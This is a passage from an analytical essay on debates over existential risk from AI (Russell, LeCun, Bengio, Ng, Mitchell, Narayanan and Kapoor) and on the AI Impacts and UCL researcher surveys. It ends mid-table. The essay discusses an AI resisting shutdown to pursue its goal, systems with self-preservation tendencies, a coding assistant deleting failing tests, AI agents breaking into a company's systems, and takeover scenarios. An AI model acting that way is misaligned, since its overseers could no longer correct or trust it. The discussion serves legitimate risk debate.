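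Russell answered him in an exchange on Facebook that year with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for bringing the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1% chance that a woman nearby will switch it off before it finishes. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves her alone and 1 if it disables her first, so it does better by disabling her. The robot resists being switched off because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a love of power.

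LeCun replied that only an incompetent designer would leave the robot that way. With a penalty of 0.5 points for harming the woman, disabling her would be worth 0.5 points and the robot would leave her alone. If it then found some other harmful shortcut, its designers could add another penalty. He and Russell therefore agree about how such a robot would behave but disagree about whether people would find and close off the dangerous shortcuts in time.

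Bengio writes that some people would welcome rule by machines, and that one of them might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself, a case LeCun's argument doesn't cover. LeCun answered in Toronto that the good side would have better AI. Bengio doubts that this would be enough, because an attacker can choose a weapon that is hard to defend against, such as a virus prepared in secret. A machine also couldn't catch the disease, whereas human armies have mostly avoided germ weapons for fear of infecting their own side.

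The way AI systems behave could weaken LeCun's argument, but greater capability alone does not, since he never claimed that machines would stay weak. Bengio wrote in 2024 that researchers had already detected inclinations towards self-preservation and control over the environment in AI systems. LeCun could reply that these inclinations come from a fault in training that engineers can correct.

### LeCun on safety by trial and repair

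That reply relies on the view that people make a machine safe by building it, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. The French site Developpez, in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, calls LeCun's position an optimism of engineering. He restated it in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also said that AI evolves gradually in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity.

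Trial and repair works for aircraft because people outside the plane survive a crash and can modify every other plane of that type. Bengio doubts that people could count on this with a superintelligent system. He points out that governments keep patching their laws after corporate lawyers find loopholes, and that it is not clear how many times they could do so against a machine better than the best legal team.

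LeCun's opponents can also use the comparison with jets. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and Russell wants something close to that for superintelligence. If LeCun would accept similar standards for AI, the remaining disagreement is partly about what a test would have to prove and whether anyone knows how to run it.

Bengio and LeCun also differ on how fast AI could advance. Bengio describes a company that has trained a system as good as the best AI researchers and could run hundreds of thousands of copies continuously. Their work might take AI from human level to far beyond it within months, leaving engineers little time between the first warning and a system they could not correct. So far AI has improved fast but in a series of releases, each giving people some chance to find faults. That fits LeCun's prediction of gradual change, but it doesn't test Bengio's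 scenario, which begins only once machines can do the research themselves.

### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun has long held that large language models will not lead to human-level AI. These models learn mostly by predicting the next word, and he thinks text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works. In a 2022 interview, he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. Later models easily answered questions about such situations.

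He has kept to the general claim. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said at a lecture in Paris in September 2026 that language models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. His alternative is an architecture called JEPA, which builds an internal representation of a situation and predicts how it will develop. According to Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*, he also told Le Point that AI smarter than people is still very far off, and mocked the self-driving cars that Silicon Valley had promised a decade earlier.

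Bengio thinks the danger of a machine depends on what it can do, not on how it reaches its answers. He conceded in 2024 that chatbots reasoned and planned worse than people. But AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, already planned better than people, though only at Go. The missing breakthrough might be a way to combine that ability with GPT-4's broad knowledge.

Progress since 2023 has weakened this argument more than any other on the sceptics' side. LeCun himself now makes an exception for mathematics and software development. In Seoul he said that in other fields, present AI only replays knowledge that people have built up. The exception for software is awkward for him because AI researchers do much of their work by writing programs. He may still be right that language models will stall before they match people at everything, plausibly on tasks in the physical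 world.

Even if language models stall, the risk would only come later, from a different kind of machine. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, where he hopes to build systems with the understanding that he says language models lack. If he succeeds, researchers will again face the question of how to control AI, and the argument that it lacks understanding won't apply to those systems.

LeCun has not changed his view of how large the danger is. In 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He accused many people in AI safety of having an agenda, by which he meant effective altruism, and called the movement "super toxic". Effective altruism may explain why some company employees worry about AI, but it does not explain why Hinton and Bengio do.

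### Ng on mechanisms and incumbents

Andrew Ng had earlier argued mainly that superintelligence was too remote to worry about, comparing the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he shifted his emphasis, asking exactly how AI would kill everyone and saying that he could not see a way. He discussed the risk with Hinton that June. Afterwards they said that they both thought AI models understand the world, and that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had.

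In December 2023 Ng described an informal experiment in his newsletter. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that humans cause most of them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never used the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign on climate change. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a language model will follow any order literally, even if that means killing people. But nobody had claimed that GPT-4 could end the world, and Ng was testing only that model, which its makers had trained to refuse harmful requests.

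People who fear extinction often reply that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which move will beat him. A stronger player is hard to predict, but the comparison only works if the machine is playing against us, which is part of what Ng disputes. Bengio gives a better answer because he names the steps: a machine protects itself, gains control of computers and robots, and releases a virus. At least one of these steps has become less hypothetical since 2023, as AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But nothing that exists is close to the step where machines manage without human labour, so progress has weakened Ng's objection without removing it.

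Ng also fears what governments will do if they believe the warnings. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that talk of extinction gave lobbyists an argument for laws that would cripple these models. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a plot by big technology companies. But Ng had not accused Hinton of dishonesty, and lobbyists can use a warning even when it is sincere.

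LeCun makes the same charge more bluntly. In a post of 22 November 2026, quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "hyping the dangers" to get open models banned and stay in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun worries more about large firms shaping the rules against newcomers than about extinction. But he also told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims could be true if the talk frightens customers and helps one company with regulators, but together they weaken the argument that fear of extinction is simply good for business.

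Bengio thought in 2024 that open models probably did more good than harm, because academics could use them for safety research. But he objects to releasing future models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, because nobody can recall or repair a model once people have downloaded it. He also says that companies have mostly lobbied against regulation. None of this refutes Ng, whose fear could come true whether or not AI threatens humanity. More capable models do not weaken his concern either, and they make open release both more valuable and riskier.

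### Mitchell on crude goals

In a 2019 New York Times article responding to Russell, Melanie Mitchell argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity, like the one in Bostrom's paperclip story, could hardly fail to see that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. In her view, common sense and values are part of intelligence, so one cannot simply give a highly intelligent machine a crude goal. The opposing claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is called the orthogonality thesis. Mitchell had also debated existential risk with Russell on a podcast two years before the Toronto debate, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

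The usual reply is that a machine may know what people want without caring about it. People understand that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but still use contraception. If training gives a machine the wrong goal, understanding its makers better will not by itself make it adopt their goals, and may help it hide that its own goal is different.

Bengio gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume superhuman intelligence. Suppose a company gives an AI system a goal *G* and a safety rule *S* written in ordinary language. No problem arises if the system can reach *G* while obeying every reasonable reading of *S*. If it can't, the search for a solution pushes it towards readings of *S* that satisfy the rule's wording but not its intent, and a system that understands language well is better at finding them. For example, suppose *G* is to win a contract and *S* is not to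 lie to the client. If an honest offer wouldn't win, the system may write a proposal that contains no false sentence but leaves out every known fault.

Progress since 2023 has strengthened part of Mitchell's argument. Language models usually interpret vague requests correctly, as Ng's failed attempt to get one to start a war suggests, so a machine now seems less likely to ruin the world through a simple misunderstanding. But a coding assistant that can explain why deleting a failed test is cheating may still delete the test. Mitchell also claimed in Toronto that machines would stay well below human ability for a long time, which is much harder to defend now.

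### Narayanan and Kapoor on probabilities

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of the risk. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways to do so. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory describes how AI and society will develop. The third way is to rely on personal judgement. Forecasters can show that their judgement is good by predicting many ordinary events, but this doesn't prove that they can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, because such rare events almost never happen, which makes the forecasts hard to check.

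Breaking the risk into steps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and experts can say only that each has a 10% to 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.1%, and multiplying the high ones gives 12.5%, which is 125 times as much.

Bengio once had more faith in such calculations. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he suggested averaging a product of uncertain quantities over values from a poll of experts. By 2024 he said he trusted polls to some extent, much as one might trust economists' long-term predictions, but that they should not drive policy alone. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say. He still thinks the 5% median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey is high enough to rule out comparisons between worrying about AI and Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies any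 sacrifice, however unlikely the loss.

They disagree about what a government should do without a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction. Bengio would take precautions, because extinction is irreversible and researchers can give plausible reasons why it might happen. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the estimates, but it doesn't follow that governments should do nothing. Cheap measures such as testing models and reporting accidents are easy to justify at almost any probability, though a ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify that way. Advances in AI since 2023 have not affected this argument, because a more powerful system still provides no record of past extinctions from which to estimate the probability.

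### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through working life. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change around a new tool. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

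They also think that control over AI depends mainly on how people deploy it. A bank, for example, can limit which accounts a program may access, have staff approve large payments, watch for strange behaviour and shut the program down, all without first proving that the model's goals are good. They think a system that followed orders literally enough to cause a disaster would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening defences where an attack or accident would do damage, and they oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

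Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and now at the French research institute Inria, takes a similar approach and studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In late September 2026 he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term, harmful once it dominates public debate. He also said he saw no real concern about an existential threat among researchers, only among young people at AI companies. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, however, almost half of the researchers who answered gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

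Bengio's automated laboratory is the hardest case for *AI as Normal Technology*, because a company that uses AI to improve AI can adopt a new model the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals and banks to change their habits. Controls on deployment may also come too late if a system causes harm during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a company's tests need the same limits and monitoring as a bank's payments, and that even an automated laboratory has to wait for experiments in the outside world.

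Rising test scores do little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion, because they predicted that AI's abilities would improve faster than its use would spread. Faster adoption across the economy would count against the argument, and so would a laboratory whose systems sped up their own improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted one limit to their thesis. In late 2025, they published a list of shared conclusions with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. One was that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon.

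### Marcus and the case for strict rules without superintelligence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models and has said for years that they are unreliable and will not lead to AGI by themselves. He still signed the pause letter. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that the country needed an AI agency, with safety reviews like those for new drugs before AI systems are widely released, and that the world also needed an international body.

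He had explained the combination that March in an essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. A machine can do great damage without being very intelligent if people connect it to something important or use it to deceive others. Marcus therefore sees the unreliability of present systems as a reason to regulate them. He thinks extinction is unlikely and worries more about disinformation, crime and accidents that could grow into a catastrophe. Better models may weaken his doubts about the technology but not this case for regulation, because more people will rely on a system that makes fewer mistakes.

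## The AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024 and the dispute over their method

The quarrel between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun showed that famous researchers disagree about extinction, but not how many other researchers share each view. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had asked about extinction directly, but only about 150 people answered each version of the question. AI Impacts repeated the survey on a much larger scale in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and again in December 2024. Newspapers reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and critics soon attacked both the number and the survey's method.

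### The 2023 survey

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) replied.

The team offered one small trial group $50 each for taking part and offered another nothing. The paid group replied much more often, so the team then offered everyone the money or an equal donation to charity. The questions took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

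The team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In all three, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the stated cause or deadline differed.

| Wording | Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
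| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Respondents disagreed far more than these medians suggest. Their answers to the general wording ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study that put the same question to 241 AI models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2%.

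As in 2022, respondents gave higher estimates when the question mentioned loss of control than when it was worded generally. The four-point gap could still be due to chance, but finding a gap in both surveys makes it more likely that naming a cause raises the estimates.

All respondents also answered the five-outcome question from the earlier surveys, which assumes that HLMI will exist. Their answers were slightly less pessimistic than those in the 2022 survey, which preceded ChatGPT's release. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

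The 9% is hard to reconcile with the 16.2%. The question that produced the 9% should have had the higher mean, because "extremely bad" covers everything in the general wording and more, and because the question assumes that HLMI exists, which should make a catastrophe more likely. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes reserve some of it for the good ones, while people asked only about extinction aren't prompted to consider alternatives.

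About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

One new question is relevant to LeCun's dispute with Russell over whether machines would seek power. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. The typical respondent gave ten of the traits at least even odds, but thought it less likely than not that such systems would "take actions to attain power", the trait that matters most to Russell's argument.

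### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, 21 months after the team collected the answers. AI Impacts' own 2023 survey was larger, although the group calls the new one the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

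| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General wording, median | 5% | 10% |
| General wording, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| All three wordings, share giving at least 10% | 46.5% | 51% |
| Want society to prioritise safety research more | 70% | 72% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress is faster | 39% | 34% |
| Most optimistic at the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Most optimistic if AI progress is slower | 35% | 34% |
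| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation by | 2116 | 2098 |

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the change, because a small shift in the answers can produce it. Across the three wordings combined, the share who gave at least 10% rose by only 4.5 points. (The combined 2023 figure, 46.5%, is an average weighted by the number of answers to each wording.) The mean on the general wording rose by two points.

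A rise of 4.5 points between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from how the team screened respondents. The team discarded 23% of the 2024 answers because they came from people who should not have been invited, and Grace and colleagues describe no such step for 2023. If a fifth of the 2023 respondents were also ineligible, and only 40% of that group gave an answer of at least 10%, the share among eligible respondents would have been about 48%, and the real rise about three points.

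It is less clear whether answers to the loss-of-control and hundred-year wordings also rose, because Portfolio gives only combined figures. The mean across all three wordings was 18.2%, so the other two must have averaged about the same as the general one.

Opinion remained widely spread. Hanania's newsletter article *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is right about the size of the risk. Researchers agree much more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to give higher priority. In 2023 the team added research on bias in AI to the examples of safety work that half of the respondents saw, and the answers did not change.

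Researchers were almost evenly split on the best pace for AI, though the share who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two results are not directly comparable, because AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic about humanity's future.

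Respondents worried more about false information than about extinction. When AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

### Sponsors and loaded questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker that supports work on existential risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Some researchers suspected that the effective altruism movement had influenced the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement's campaigns on AI, told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda for the AI industry".

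Katja Grace answered this and other objections in AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ. She says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, whom the team pays to reduce non-response bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then reintroduce it to please funders.

Sponsors can influence a survey by choosing its subject, and a funder with no interest in extinction would probably not have paid for this one, but it is harder to see how these funders could have changed the answers. The team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, and AI Impacts released the code for a reanalysis in December 2024, so readers can redo the calculations. A differently organised poll also gave a similar result on a similar question. Grace and colleagues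 cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up, close to the 68% in their own survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he found the questions slanted. He pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will build HLMI, which not every AI researcher expects, and said that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much to worry.

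Dietterich is right about the five-outcome question, whose answers are conditional on HLMI. But this doesn't explain the headline result, because none of the three wordings of the extinction question is conditional on HLMI, and the median answers to them were 5% or 10%.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present problems. The survey's loss-of-control wording did briefly name a cause, and respondents gave higher estimates. A detailed scenario might have lowered the estimates, since respondents could have looked for the step where it fails.

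Grace replied to such critics that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take existential risk seriously, and that it need not exclude other concerns. That justifies asking the question, but any question that names extinction also prompts researchers to think of it. When a team at University College London let researchers describe their biggest worry in their own words, only 3% mentioned extinction.

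Some critics also said that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. This complaint was reasonable for the 2022 survey but mistaken for the 2023 one, in which 95% of respondents answered one of three wordings of the question. Each person saw only one wording, so the count for any single wording can make it look as if most respondents skipped the subject. Because the team assigned the wordings at random, even the 655 people who received the hundred-year version are a fair sample of everyone who took the survey, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

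### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 85% of the people who received the invitation in 2023 did not reply. A reader commenting on Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that many researchers are not concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. If so, the result overstates how worried the field is.

Grace and colleagues looked up information about 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. Researchers who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. This supports the guess of Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at Hugging Face, that such surveys attract junior people. The skew probably matters little, though, because seniority hardly affected how likely respondents thought an extremely bad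 outcome was. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but their lower response rate probably also had little effect, because only about one in ten AI authors is a woman. People who had studied in Asia replied slightly less often than average and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate reduced the survey's overall estimate.

Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish there may well consider the focus on extinction a distraction, and including them would have made the sample more representative of AI research, broadly defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that expert surveys in general may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential. That could raise or lower estimates of the risk,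 because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has reason to hope for larger benefits and to fear greater harm.

The opinions of people who did not reply are unknown, but we can calculate how much non-response bias it would take to produce the survey's result. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. If only half of all AI authors held that view, response rates of 17.4% among them and 12.6% among the rest would still have produced the 58%. The response rates of industry and academic researchers differed by more than that. Ordinary non-response bias could therefore have turned a true median of 3% or 4% into the published 5%.

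A higher response rate among worried researchers could not easily have produced the large minority who see a serious danger. In the same survey, 38% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If the true share of researchers with that view were 10%, they would have had to reply at a rate of about 57% and everyone else at about 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers to almost the same question from the audience of an event at Harvard, whose members had chosen to come. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers, although differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap.

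Grace doubts that the bias was large. Most people did not know that the survey would ask about extinction, and those who found out rarely left. Some 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 answered nothing, but those 492 could see only three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If researchers who dismiss the risk avoided the subject, more of them should have quit when they reached it. Grace adds that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question, the median would still be 5%.

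She admits that safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, and says that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. Others refuse on principle, as Dietterich did. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they expected such research to do harm, for example by drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

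Grace takes this to mean that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, though she thinks the true figure is lower. If 10% did, and all of them would have put the worst outcome below 5%, the share who gave at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53% and the median would stay at 5%. If a sixth did, as two out of 12 would suggest, the share would be almost exactly half. Both calculations assume that the other non-respondents think like the respondents.

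Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "very little" thought (they could not remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Someone who has hardly thought about a subject is more likely to take a 15-minute survey for $50 than out of interest in the subject. People who took part because they fear AI can't have produced the 5% median, since it stays the same without them.

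This test counters the suspicion that the survey merely recorded the opinions of the safety community. It can't rule out a bias among uninterested researchers. Some who have never thought about extinction by AI may consider the idea silly, recognise the survey and delete the e-mail, leaving the more open-minded ones to answer. The test also doesn't show that the uninterested respondents reached their opinion independently. By October 2023, newspapers had been reporting Hinton's warnings for months, and a respondent with no view might have borrowed his. Finally, the test can't show whether people with no settled view mean anything definite by 5%.

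### What a researcher means by 5%

People who are not used to thinking about tiny probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". This objection is serious because people in an experiment by Karger and colleagues gave drastically lower estimates when shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many people who wrote 20% or 50% meant.

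She also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk should give lower estimates than other researchers, since they must have come across such comparisons. Their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. This is her weakest reply, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

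Grace is probably right that most respondents did not mean one in a million. But her arguments don't rule out that a researcher who wrote 5% would have written 0.5% if the question had been asked differently. The experiment's participants were college graduates, and AI researchers are more used to working with numbers, so the effect may be much smaller for them. AI Impacts could test this by showing the lightning example to a random half of its next respondents.

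### Guesses about something that has never happened

Dietterich told Scientific American that he did not think most people who answer these surveys carry out a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to justify their predictions. Inconsistencies in the answers support his view. In 2023, the date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance again depended on the wording of the question. It was 17 years away when the team asked for a year and 34 years away when it asked for probabilities. The earlier gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations also remained in both surveys.

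In the newsletter post *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds other answers absurd. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. Mowshowitz argues that a machine that beats people at everything, and works in a completely different way from a brain, would be vastly better from the start. The median answer is still consistent with AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, which a machine only slightly better and cheaper than every worker would meet. But he is right that many respondents seem not to have thought through what HLMI would mean.

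Grace and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", but add that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. Averaging works when people make different mistakes that cancel out. AI researchers read the same papers and the same news, so many of them may be wrong in the same direction.

Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. The first is that governments already guess about the future when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and a large group of informed people may guess better than whichever official is in charge. The second is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which would be very reassuring if true. She told New Scientist that the belief in a risk that isn't tiny was "much more telling than the exact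 percentage risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

The second reason is better, and the objection doesn't refute it. A minister who multiplied 5% by the world's population to decide how much to spend on AI safety would be relying on a number that changes with the question's wording. But the surveys also measure what researchers believe, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the researchers are right. On every wording in 2023, at least four in ten put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more, so the profession doesn't dismiss the idea. However, the Examiner's title leaves out permanent disempowerment.

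### Why so few act on their answers

Most people who believed their work had a one in ten chance of helping to end humanity would presumably stop or try to make it safer. Yet few AI researchers work on existential risk, and in 2024 only a third of respondents thought slower progress would be best. Of those asked, 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 63% preferred the current speed or a faster one, so if the answers are representative, at least 14% of researchers held both views.

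In 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem in Russell's argument very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In the same survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers may think that there are good reasons for concern but that the public is afraid for the wrong ones.

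Researchers may stay in their jobs because anyone who resigned would be replaced, so a single researcher can do nothing about the danger. That doesn't explain the answers on pace, because respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

Some respondents probably think the benefits are worth the risk. Two thirds in 2023 expected HLMI to do more good than harm, and those who hope it will cure diseases have a reason to want it soon. Some may also doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer unless people used the extra time well. Others may think there is no hurry, since they expect HLMI only in the 2040s or later and, like Ng in 2016, see little useful work to do yet.

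Researchers can also want more safety research without doing it themselves, just as a heart surgeon can believe the world spends too little on preventing pandemics and remain a heart surgeon. The 72% who said society should give safety research more priority did not promise to change fields, and it would be unreasonable to call them insincere for that.

One explanation is that many respondents don't hold the belief at all and gave a number only because they were filling in a form. Answers changed with the wording of the questions, and people who had hardly thought about the subject still gave answers, both of which fit this explanation. AI Impacts could test it by asking the same people the same question a few months later. A researcher who answered 10% in May and 0.1% in September would not have had a settled belief to act on.

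## Surveys that ask researchers which risks matter most, 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts asked about extinction directly, which may have created some of the concern it measured. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words, and only 3% of the replies named existential risk. The 3% and the AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10% measure different things, but both can be right only if many researchers who see a serious risk of extinction worry more about something else.

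### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues are social scientists who study science and technology. They think it is a mistake to ask AI researchers for forecasts, because this treats the researchers as having special access to the future and hides how much they differ. The team wanted to know whether the few famous people who dominate the public debate speak for the field, and how far researchers' opinions differ from the public's.

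They counted as an AI researcher anyone who had posted a paper in arXiv's AI, machine learning, computer vision or language categories between January 2020 and February 2024. They found 165,226 people and invited a random sample of 99,516. This group is broader than the one AI Impacts surveys, because preprints don't need to be accepted by a conference and the group includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study them. Still, three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. Some 77% worked at universities or research organisations. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China, and the survey was available only in English.

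The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey, or 4.3% counting only those whose answers the team analysed. AI Impacts also criticises the team for excluding about a fifth of the completed surveys and reporting no effort to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which probably explains the exclusions. Unlike AI Impacts, the team did not pay respondents, so people interested in the subject had more reason than others to reply.

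About 87% of the respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When the Office for National Statistics asked the British public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups agreed much more about what could go wrong. Given a list of possible harms, both chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime most often. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those working in Britain answered much like the rest.

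### Sorting 3,718 worries

The survey became well known for asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The question received 3,718 free-text answers. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher first divided a tenth of them into 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including one for replies that did not address the question, and gave each answer up to three. Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in her article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

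The table lists the eight most common codes, followed by the five that could include a fear of losing control to advanced AI.

| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or others |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
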